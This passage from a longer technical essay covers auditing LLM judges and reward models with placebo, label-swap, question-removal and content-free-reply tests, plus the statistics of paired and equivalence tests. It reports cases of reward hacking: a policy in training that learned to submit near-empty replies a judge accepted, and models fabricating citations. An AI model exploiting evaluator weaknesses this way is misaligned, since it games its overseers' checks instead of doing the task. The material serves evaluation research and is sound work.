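A simpler explanation is that the judges responded to the extra text itself. Each added passage began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the evaluation, and the experiment had no control passage of the same length that left out the consequences. A passage about the evaluation's schedule, for example, would have been a placebo test of the audit. If it had also reduced the share of unsafe verdicts, the stakes would not have been the cause.

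The pattern is also less consistent than the paper suggests. The paper reports that 58 of 72 results on HarmBench and WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, were at or below zero. The full tables show 46 decreases, 10 zeros and 16 increases. HarmBench had 30 decreases and 3 increases, but WildGuard had 16 and 13. The results aren't independent, because the researchers compared all three altered prompts with the same baseline run. If a judge was unusually strict in that run, all three comparisons would show leniency. On MT-Bench, which the count leaves out, the judges called refusals unsafe more often under every altered prompt.

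Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias. But their search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". It would be surprising if a model never used any of these words while discussing thousands of answers, many of them about dangerous activities. The search may have failed, and they report no positive control, such as a passage of reasoning that mentions retraining, to show that it worked.

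### When a label is real evidence

Changing the label on an answer can reasonably change what a judge believes about it, even though the text stays the same. Suppose a judge can't check two conflicting answers about a rare disease, one labelled as a specialist's and the other as a layperson's. If specialists are right 90% of the time and laypeople 60%, and exactly one answer is right, the odds favour the specialist's answer by (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1. A judge that ignored the labels would make more mistakes. Dates can also be informative, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. Even the label "LLM" was informative in the summary experiment, at least by the judges' own preferences, since they nearly always preferred a language model's summary to a traditional program's.

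This objection is weaker when the judge can check the content. Tapwal's judges had the source text, and people with the same material recognised most pairs as ties. The evaluator's purpose also matters. A medical search tool might reasonably trust specialists, but a benchmark that compares models should not give one of them credit for its reputation.

Placebo labels only partly avoid the objection that a judge can reasonably treat a label as evidence, because the judge has no information showing that a credible badge is meaningless. An auditor can tell the judge that the labels were assigned at random, or use labels that no sensible reader would treat as evidence.

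Authorship labels also sway people, so human judgements are not a neutral reference. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested judgements of literary style and found that labels of human or AI authorship shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the text labelled as human. The shift was 34.3 points for a group of 13 AI models.

### Stronger judges

Most of these judges were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Recent results suggest that labels still affect stronger judges, but usually less.

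*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients that models had selected from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal the source. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own, and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Compared with their blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own 0.28 points higher, while GPT-5.5 scored sets labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower.

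The effect also appeared in ratings of research proposals, but its direction depended on the question. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 on a 10-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A judge can therefore pass a blind test of self-preference and still fail when answers are labeled by author, whether or not the labels are correct.

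Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used even newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In a preregistered experiment, each judge scored four of Popov's own documents 152 times under each of six file names, such as "Document_from_ChatGPT". The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, but effects within a single document could be much larger. Sonnet's average score for a book extract varied by up to 0.85 points between file names, nearly half the gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated documents.

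Sonnet scored the book extract 0.56 points lower and an economics answer 0.75 points higher when they carried Claude's name instead of a rival's. These effects partly cancelled out, so the average over the four documents was −0.10. Four documents are too few to show how common such differences are, however many times a judge scores them, but a second experiment with 90 machine-written texts also found that label effects varied between texts. On average, each of the three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower with an AI model's name than with a person's name.

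How the label reaches the judge also matters. Popov put the file name in the prompt because the service that connected to the models removed the names of uploaded files. Claude's name in the prompt raised the average score Sonnet gave the economics answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the score was lower with Claude's name (4.49) than without it (4.77). An auditor should therefore present labels the same way the judge will receive them in use.

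### Could the judge recognise the test?

A capable judge may notice that a test is artificial and behave differently. Identical texts attributed to different authors look contrived, so the cleanest test may also be the easiest to recognise. If the judge does recognise it, a pass would reveal little about how the judge treats labels in ordinary work.

The auditor can make the test less obvious by showing one answer and one label per conversation, as Popov did, and by mixing the altered cases with ordinary ones. More realistically, the auditor can take cases the judge has already scored with their real labels, remove the labels and have the judge score them again. Because a judge's verdicts also vary by chance, the auditor should rescore some cases with the labels left in place. If the verdicts change more when the labels are missing, developers can usually remove labels before the judge sees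 them, which is much easier than removing the influence of length or tone.

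## Removing the question or the content of the answer

The tests described so far change something irrelevant, and the score should stay the same. An auditor can also remove something essential, such as the question or the substance of the answer. The score should then change, and if it doesn't, that is evidence that the evaluator is unsound.

A removal test replaces the no-effect assumption with the assumption that the evaluator can't recover the missing information from what is left. Small samples can let a flawed evaluator pass a placebo test, but in a removal test they can hide a real drop in the score, making it look as if a sound evaluator's score didn't depend on what the auditor removed.

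### Deleting or swapping the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution to a mathematics question is correct. They scored 32 solutions to each question, deleted part of the input and scored the solutions again. The scores generally changed least when the researchers deleted the question, and most when they deleted all the steps and left only the final answer.

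They also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The table shows the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. For the last column, they gave the reward model each solution with the question from a different problem.

| Solutions and reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, small reward model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
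| Qwen 7B, larger reward model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, model scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, model scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question removed 0.4 of the 2.1 points that the small reward model had added, or about a fifth. It removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points added by the model that scored whole Llama solutions. Most of the benefit survived in every row, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem.

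The results for swapped questions don't fit the stronger versions of that claim. A reward model that ignored the question would have selected equally good solutions whichever question it received, but the benefit disappeared or nearly disappeared in three of the four rows. A sound evaluator would also lose its benefit, because almost every solution is wrong for the swapped question and there is no reason to prefer one to another. Only the small Qwen reward model kept about half of its 2.1-point benefit, which is too little to support much of a conclusion.

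The reward models could probably do without the question because many solutions repeat it. A solution that starts with "three pens at £4 each cost £12" leaves little doubt about what the question was. An ideal evaluator that saw only the answer y would average over the questions it might belong to:

r(y) = Σ P(x | y) × P(y is correct | x),

where the sum runs over all possible questions x. If the answer points to a single question, this is almost the same as the score with the question present, so an unchanged score is no sign of a flaw. If the answer is just "12", it could belong to thousands of questions, and the score should move towards the low rate at which 12 is the right answer to anything. An auditor who wants a powerful test should therefore use answers that don't give the question away. One way to find them is to ask a language model to guess the question from the answer and keep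 the answers for which it fails.

Another test keeps the question but changes a detail that determines the answer. Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each question with random ones, which changed scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They interpret this as further evidence that reward models score solutions for consistency. But a correct solution usually becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change, so a sound evaluator's score should change too. Xu and colleagues report only the size of each change, so it is unclear whether the scores of correct solutions fell, as they should have, while those of wrong solutions stayed low.

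### Answers to someone else's question

Reward models are rarely trained on answers without questions, so their scores may be erratic when the question is missing. Pairing the answer with a question from another prompt keeps the usual format. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to train reward models in *RRM*.

Features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase are context-free artefacts, meaning that they have nothing to do with the user's request. In ordinary training data, both answers in a pair address the question, so a reward model can learn to rely on these artefacts without using the question.

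To break this link, Liu and colleagues added four answers from two other prompts to each prompt's original two. Each of the prompt's own answers should beat each borrowed one, which gives eight new comparisons. The researchers labelled the six possible pairs of borrowed answers as ties. An answer that won its original comparison, perhaps partly because of its length, now also loses some comparisons and ties in others.

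Many of the new comparisons were too easy to teach the model much. The researchers therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these increased the training data from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the improvement came from hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the new reward model selected the best of 64 answers, its selections averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model. This suggests that the new model relied less on length, but not that it relied on length the right amount.

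An auditor can use the same kind of pair to test a finished evaluator. Suppose annotators compared two answers to a question about tax, and the auditor shows those answers to the evaluator under a question about gardening. If the evaluator still picks the annotators' choice in 75% of such pairs, its preferences don't depend much on the question. But they aren't necessarily spurious, because one answer may be more truthful or better written whatever the question.

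Like Crome's tie labels, the labels in *RRM* are only approximately right. If a user asks for malware, a polite refusal taken from another prompt is better than an answer that supplies the malware, but the method would label the refusal the loser.

### Answers with no content

The auditor can also keep the question and remove the substance of the answer. In 2024, researchers showed that a program that gave the same reply to every prompt could achieve high win rates on popular automatic benchmarks. They wrote the reply to exploit the judge's instructions, so the result is better evidence about deliberate cheating than about how judges treat ordinary bad answers.

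Blank or nearly blank answers are a simpler test because nobody has to design them for a particular judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying them after a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was submitting only a few words announcing a solution, which the judge kept accepting. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it.

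The researchers then gave a range of judges ten such replies to the questions in five benchmarks. Each reply was a punctuation mark, a blank space or a generic opening phrase. The *false-acceptance rate*, which should be zero, is the share of these replies that a judge marked as correct.

| Judge | Average | Highest for one reply on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
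| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the researchers' own judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A verifier can have a serious weakness even when its average acceptance rate is low, because a policy in training needs only one reply that works. General-Verifier rejected most of the replies almost every time, but it accepted one of them on 87% of the questions in one benchmark.

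Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of real attempts at questions, Qwen2.5-72B was 94.3% accurate and o1 95.7%, yet Qwen's false-acceptance rate for empty replies was about eleven times o1's. Models attempting a question seldom submit a single punctuation mark, so a judge's accuracy on their answers is weak evidence of how it would treat one.

A judge that rejected everything would have a false-acceptance rate of zero, so a low rate is not enough either. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the smallest had the lowest rate, but its agreement with human verdicts was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge on data that included 20,000 opening sentences from machine-written solutions, labelled as incorrect. It does better on both measures, and its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90.

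Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Deleting the question from the judge's prompt worked better. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on another mathematics benchmark. This may be because a judge with the question matches the reference answer to it, then approves the policy's reply without properly checking it. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

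This result also shows that a judge doesn't always need the question. A judge that has the correct answer can often grade a response by comparing two numbers, so it is no cause for concern if its verdict stays the same when the question is removed. Without a reference answer, the question is usually the judge's only way to tell what a good answer would be.

### Do newer judges still accept them?

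Some newer judges do much better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems, using one reply from each of 14 families of content-free answers. Most of the families came from a 2026 study by Huang and others, which also found that a model trained against a weak judge can learn to submit such replies instead of solving the problem. xVerify, a judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 replies on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the replies.

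Training a judge specifically to verify answers can also make it worse in this respect. One of the seven judges, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (0.979 compared with 0.933), but it accepted two of the replies on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

Finding no false acceptances on a few replies is weak reassurance. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's false-acceptance rate for one reply could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its family. Even a judge that rejects a reply on all 471 problems might accept it up to about 0.6% of the time, and a training run can involve tens of thousands of answers. Which accepted replies a policy would learn to use also depends on how often it produces them.

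A judge could also pass this test by rejecting any answer shorter than ten words. To check whether the judge responds to content, the auditor needs answers that look normal but contain nothing useful, such as a full-length, well-formatted solution to a different problem. A judge that accepts a blank reply has a dangerous weakness but may still rank real answers well, so the test does not measure the quality of its everyday verdicts.

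### Predicting preferences from surface features

The auditor can also train a second model on inputs that leave out the content and check how well it predicts the preferences. The idea comes from research on language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several groups trained classifiers on the second sentence alone. The classifiers did far better than chance, even though the correct label depends on both sentences, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" more often in contradictions.

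For preferences, a simple version uses only features that a program can count:

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in headings + …).

If this predictor is right in 80% of comparisons, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy on the same data without evaluating whether anything in the answers is true. An accuracy of 82% is then much less impressive than if the predictor were right in only 55% of comparisons.

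Naboulsi (2026) built such a predictor in the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The main analysis covered 12 open models from three families at different stages of training, from base models, which only predict text, to finished assistants. Each model answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine under four prompts. A language-model judge with web search helped decide which citations were fake.

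One prompt asked for at least two citations. Since a longer answer has room for more citations, another prompt served as a placebo by asking for an answer of comparable length without mentioning sources. Among models trained beyond the base stage, an estimated 34.3% of answers contained a fake citation under a neutral prompt, 45.5% under the length-matched prompt and 73.8% under the prompt that asked for citations.

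Asking for citations therefore added 28.4 points beyond the effect of asking for length. The registered analysis gave 12.6 points. It accepted any citation that a database search had marked as real, but a hand check found that only 12 of 20 such labels were correct. Naboulsi therefore had the judge examine those citations as well.

Some of the 28.4 points may arise because models gave more citations when prompted for them, and an answer counted as fabricated if any one of its citations was fake. If each citation independently had a 50% chance of being fake, 50% of answers with one citation would contain a fake, compared with 75% of answers with two. Naboulsi found that adjusting for the number of citations weakened the association considerably but did not remove it.

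### What the citation counter showed

The surface-only predictor in the study used four features: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, how plausible the cited authors looked, and how plausible the publication venues looked. It had no information about whether a cited work existed. It appears to have been trained to predict whether an answer came from a base model or a later version, not which answer people preferred. It scored the finished assistant's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs from a model family absent from its training data.

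After seeing the data, Naboulsi compared answers with equal numbers of citations to find which feature was responsible. The figure fell to 51.6%, and Naboulsi concludes that the predictor rewarded the number of citations and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48 pairs, the predictor chose the assistant's answer 38 times. That split is unlikely to be due to chance, so plausible details may matter when both answers contain citations. The study has few such pairs because base models rarely cite anything.

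The study also included a placebo test of the predictor, which compared two intermediate stages of training. The test's no-effect assumption was false because the later models gave almost twice as many citations. As a result, the predictor appeared biased toward the later stage, which it preferred 64.7% of the time. With equal numbers of citations, the figure was 50.4%.

Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to recall it. If training rewards the appearance of support, it should encourage invented sources most on these questions. Fabrication on them rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it did not rise significantly faster than on questions about well-known works.

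The test had only 73% power for the effect Naboulsi had planned to detect. With three more models, power rose to 83% and the estimate moved slightly in the wrong direction. By the formula for a passed placebo test, a null result at that power and a size of 0.05 multiplies the odds against an effect that large by about 5.6. Models trained to follow instructions may therefore invent citations because someone asked for them, a more mundane possible explanation of the main finding that Naboulsi acknowledges.

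### Does the evaluator take the shortcut?

The citation comparison did not include an actual reward model. The predictor shows that counting citations would be enough to favour the models that fabricate more, but not that any evaluator in use counts citations. Every surface-only predictor has this limit. In *JudgmentBench*, for instance, a program could rank the legal documents by length alone, but that does not show that the attorneys relied on length.

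To find out whether an evaluator takes a shortcut, the auditor has to look at the pairs where the shortcut favors the worse answer. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of a benchmark's pairs. One evaluator is right 85% of the time, whether or not the longer answer is better. Another is right in 95% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and in 45% of the rest. Both have an overall accuracy of 85%, but only the second evaluator's results suggest that it relies on length. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in length would test this more directly.

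A surface-only predictor can also serve as a minimum standard. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether language-model judges could read programs without running them and separate those that worked from wrong ones that had slipped past the tests. It measured how often a working program ranked above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking by code length gave 67% and 63% in two sets of cases. GPT-5.6 reached 96% in both, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 90% and 89%. The paper labels the comparison exploratory, but the gap is large enough that code length alone can't explain either judge's success. Length could still sway some of their verdicts.

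If the predictor does no better than chance, the auditor has ruled out only shortcuts that this predictor could learn. For example, a predictor that counts words and headings would miss an evaluator's preference for a confident tone.

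## Separating a real effect from noise

Even with well-made pairs, the average difference in score depends partly on which prompts the auditor sampled, so a small difference may be due to chance.

In a hypothetical audit of a reward model, the auditor adds bold type to 400 answers, each to a different prompt, and subtracts the plain version's score from the bold version's. The differences average 0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.

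### The standard error of a paired difference

The standard error measures how much the average typically varies from one sample to the next. For n independent pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of s,

standard error = s / √n.

Here the standard error is 1/√400, or 0.05. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average of 0.06, from −0.04 to 0.16. The data are therefore consistent with no effect and with an effect more than twice the estimate. If bold type really added 0.06, a sample of this size would give a significant result only about 22% of the time.

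Suppose the auditor tests 4,000 pairs and gets the same average and standard deviation. The standard error falls to 0.016 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.09, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula uses the spread of the differences, which is usually much smaller than the spread of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3, an auditor who compared 400 bold answers with 400 plain ones as separate groups would get a standard error of 0.21 and would need 18 times as many answers to match the precision of the paired analysis.

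### Shared prompts and inconsistent judges

The 4,000 pairs might come from only 400 prompts, with ten answers to each. If bold type raises the score of one answer to a how-to question, it will probably raise the scores of the other nine. When each prompt has m pairs and the differences within a prompt have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.67 to 0.026, and the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.11. An auditor who ignored the shared prompts would find a significant effect about 24% of the time when there was none. Fowler and Hall's 27% rate for coastal counties came from the same kind of mistake. The simplest solution is to average the ten differences for each prompt and analyse the 400 averages.

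A language-model judge may also score the same text differently each time. Suppose the true differences vary between pairs with variance τ², and each score has random variance ω². If the judge scores each version k times, then

standard error = √[(τ² + 2ω²/k) / n].

If τ² is 0.6 and ω² is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 when the judge scores each version once. With 400 pairs, scoring each version ten times lowers the standard error from 0.05 to 0.04. Using the same 8,000 scores on 4,000 different pairs lowers it to 0.016. New pairs are therefore usually a better use of the scores, unless the auditor wants to know about particular texts, as Popov did with his four documents. An auditor who repeats the scoring should average the repeats first, because counting them as 4,000 separate pairs would give a standard error of 0.016 instead of the correct 0.04.

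### From a reward difference to a win rate

A score difference of 0.06 is easier to interpret as a win rate. The Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(0.06), or 51.5%, and the interval from 0.03 to 0.09 becomes about 50.7% to 52.2%. The conversion works only if the scores are still on the scale the model learned in training. If a developer has since divided them all by 10, the same preference will look much weaker.

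Other ways of calculating the win rate give different answers. If the differences follow a normal distribution, converting each one to a probability and averaging the results gives 51.2%, and the bold version scores higher in 52.4% of pairs. An auditor should say which figure a report uses. A pairwise evaluator that outputs only a choice shows how often the bold version wins but not by how much, so detecting this effect 80% of the time would take about 3,400 choices, compared with 2,200 pairs of scores.

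The effect also varies a lot from answer to answer. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the standard deviation of 1 reflects real differences in how it responds to the edits. For about 95% of answers, adding bold changes the score by between −1.9 and 2.0, which corresponds to win rates from 13% to 88%.

### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary placebo test assumes no effect unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. In *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) recommend reversing the burden of proof with an *equivalence test*. The researcher chooses a margin in advance and assumes that the effect is at least that large, in either direction, unless the data show that it is smaller.

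With a margin of 0.10, the auditor runs one test to rule out effects of 0.10 or more and another to rule out effects of −0.10 or less. Both must be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Hartman and Hidalgo prefer a slightly different test that has more power in small samples, but with hundreds of pairs the results are practically identical.

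| Sample | 95% interval | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs, one per prompt | −0.038 to 0.158 | −0.022 to 0.142 | Pass | Fail |
| 4,000 pairs, one per prompt | 0.029 to 0.091 | 0.034 to 0.086 | Fail | Pass |
| 4,000 pairs, ten per prompt | 0.008 to 0.112 | 0.016 to 0.104 | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, bold type raises the score, but by less than 0.10, so the results don't contradict each other. In the third row, the effect is probably real, but the auditor can't quite show that it is small enough.

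Hartman and Hidalgo give an example from Los Angeles, where officials had moved many voters' polling places. To test whether this reduced turnout, researchers had to check that the affected voters had previously lived about as far from their polling places as other voters. The groups differed by about 60 yards, which was highly statistically significant because the study covered millions of voters, but they easily passed an equivalence test with a margin of 98 yards.

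Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence testing a reasonable guard against treating an imprecise pass as strong evidence, but they point out that an imprecise test provides little evidence under either null hypothesis. The 400-pair audit, for example, passes one test and fails the other on the same data. At that sample size, a reward model with no bias at all would fail the equivalence test 72% of the time, so failing it is hardly evidence of bias. Unlike the ordinary test, though, the equivalence test gives developers a reason to collect more data.

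### Choosing the margin

The data in the second row pass with a margin of 0.10 but would fail with a margin of 0.08. Hartman and Hidalgo want researchers to choose the margin based on their knowledge of the subject. They also recommend reporting the smallest symmetric margin that the data support, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice. That margin is ±0.086 for the 4,000 separate prompts and ±0.142 for the 400.

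They suggest a default of 0.36 standard deviations of the variable for researchers with no strong view, but warn that it does not guarantee a small bias. This default would be far too large for the reward model in the example, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3. The margin would be 1.08 points, enough for the bold version to win about 75% of the time.

Their other suggestion, to compare the margin with the effect the study is trying to measure, works better here. Suppose the reward model scores one chatbot 0.30 higher than another. If the first chatbot always uses bold and the second never does, a bias of 0.10 could explain a third of the lead. That might be acceptable if the study only needs to find out which chatbot is better, but probably not if it is measuring the size of the lead.

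Training may require a much smaller margin. At the penalty strength Lamparth and colleagues used, a lead of 0.10 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 148 in the ideal solution. Keeping that factor below 1.5 would require a margin of about 0.008. The auditor would then need about 130,000 pairs to give an unbiased reward model an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 860 for a margin of 0.10.

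### Testing fifty features

An auditor who tests fifty independent features at the 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms on average, even if none of the features affects the evaluator's scores. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/50, the second with 0.05/49 and so on, and reports only the features before the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The auditor compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/50, finds the last one that meets its limit and reports every feature up to that rank.

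Say that six features have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.00109 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.00111 | 0.006 |

Holm's correction finds two effects and the false-discovery procedure finds five. The false-discovery procedure is better for an initial screening if the auditor plans to retest the features on new prompts and can tolerate an occasional false positive. Holm's correction makes more sense when each reported bias has serious consequences, such as a public accusation or an expensive retraining run.

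Hartman and Hidalgo point out that correcting for multiple tests makes failures rarer in ordinary placebo tests, which perversely helps a researcher who wants to pass. In an equivalence test, the same correction makes passing harder, so an auditor who publishes a list of the features that passed should apply it. The claim that all fifty effects are within the margin needs no correction, because it requires every feature to pass, and a feature outside the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

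### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these methods to test 26 reward models on RM-Bench. For each pair of answers, it calculates the model's confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins.

Researchers then alter the prompt or the answers and recalculate the confidence. The null hypothesis is that the alteration leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged, and the alternative is that it lowers confidence.

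The test statistic is the average loss of confidence divided by its standard error. The researchers randomly reverse the sign of each pair's loss and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If the alteration had no effect, the original and altered versions would be interchangeable, so the recalculated statistics show what chance alone can produce. If b of the B recalculated statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so 4 out of 9,999 gives 0.0005. The researchers also report an effect size, the average loss divided by its standard deviation, and adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure so that its limits can differ between tests.

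The researchers prefer this method to an ordinary t-test because changes in confidence often don't follow a normal distribution. For one alteration, they report that p-values from a rank-based test had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the t-test's, but a correlation of 0.97 with those from their own method. Non-normal data alone seldom cause such a large gap unless the sample is very small. A two-sided t-test, which would also count gains in confidence, could explain it.

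The table shows how many of the 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence on general chat questions.

| Alteration | Models affected |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around the prompt's punctuation | 3 |
| Random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 20 |
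| Longer answers | 4 |
| Markdown structure in the answers | 9 |
| Answers translated into another language | 22 |
| Answers translated and given more structure | 11 |

The 107 significant results out of 260 far exceed the 13 expected by chance at the 5% level. The paper states that 80.7% of the models failed at least one test, but its table shows 22 of 26, or 85%. Significant losses were much rarer in mathematics and code.

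The correction seems to strongly affect which results count as significant. An effect size of 0.109 is significant for one model, but 0.192 is not for another. The test statistic equals the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs, so on the same pairs the larger effect should have the smaller p-value.

The test also has a narrower purpose than a placebo test of the evaluator. It alters both answers in the same way, so a bonus for Markdown can cancel out, as it could in reWordBench. It also counts only losses, because Zang and colleagues argue that a gain in confidence isn't a risk anyone needs to fix. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B therefore passed the tests for length and Markdown structure, even though it became considerably more confident when the answers were longer (effect size −0.38) or had Markdown structure (−0.49). If the alteration leaves the difference in quality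 unchanged, a large gain shows that the model responds to something irrelevant, just as a large loss does.

Some of the edits changed the quality of the answers. In the paper's example of a longer answer, the original correctly says that the 23rd of a month starting on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the longer version says Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef" and the edited version removes the mistake. If edits like these were common, some of the lost confidence was justified. This is especially important for synonyms, which affected 20 of the models.

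The researchers also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once on ordinary data and once on altered data. The more confidence a reward model lost, the worse its altered-data policy did against the ordinary one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much weaker predictor, at −0.26. But the researchers had picked five models that lost little confidence and five that lost a lot, and leaving out the middle tends to exaggerate a correlation.

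### Selective reporting in both directions

Eggers and colleagues describe how social scientists want their own placebo tests to pass and those of their rivals to fail. Developers of AI evaluators and their critics have the same conflicting interests.

A critic can make an unbiased evaluator look biased by testing fifty features and publishing only the two or three failures, or by trying different versions of one test. If the critic tries ten independent sets of prompts, an unbiased evaluator has a 40% chance of failing at least once at the 5% level. A developer can hide a real bias by using small samples or leaving out the failures.

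Equivalence tests stop developers from benefiting from small samples, but developers can still game them by choosing the margin after seeing the results. A developer who sees that 400 pairs support a margin of ±0.142 can claim to have planned a margin of ±0.15 all along. Developers can also repeat the test until it passes. If the true bias equals the margin, one test has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, but ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

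Either side can also decide after seeing the result whether a feature was supposed to matter. The developer can argue that headings help readers if the reward model favours them, or count headings as a placebo test it passed if it ignores them. Eggers and colleagues warn of a similar problem when researchers analyse several outcomes and choose later which one to call the placebo.

Preregistration prevents much of this if the auditor publishes the plan before scoring anything. The plan should name the evaluator's version and explain why each feature is irrelevant to the quality the evaluator should measure. It should also specify the source of the prompts, the number of pairs, the treatment of shared prompts, the margin, the correction for multiple tests and the rules for excluding pairs. Readers can then see whether the results omit any planned test. Preregistration can't correct for a sample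 that is too small or an edit that changes the quality of the answer.

Cheating is also easier with an AI evaluator than with an election study, because anyone with access can run the whole test in an afternoon and register it only if the result is favourable. Using prompts that don't exist yet, such as questions users will submit the following month, makes this harder. But a private trial on similar prompts could still show which features are likely to pass, so the developer and an outside critic should each choose some of the features.

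## Testing the audit with arbitrary features and planted biases

An auditor can also study an evaluator without editing answers, by labeling the features of existing answers and using a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the score. One dataset can cover many features, but features often occur together in existing answers, so the estimate for one feature may include the effect of another. To check the method, the auditor can run it on features that can't affect the score, where it should find no effect. They can also plant a bias and see whether the method detects it.

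### Feature imprint

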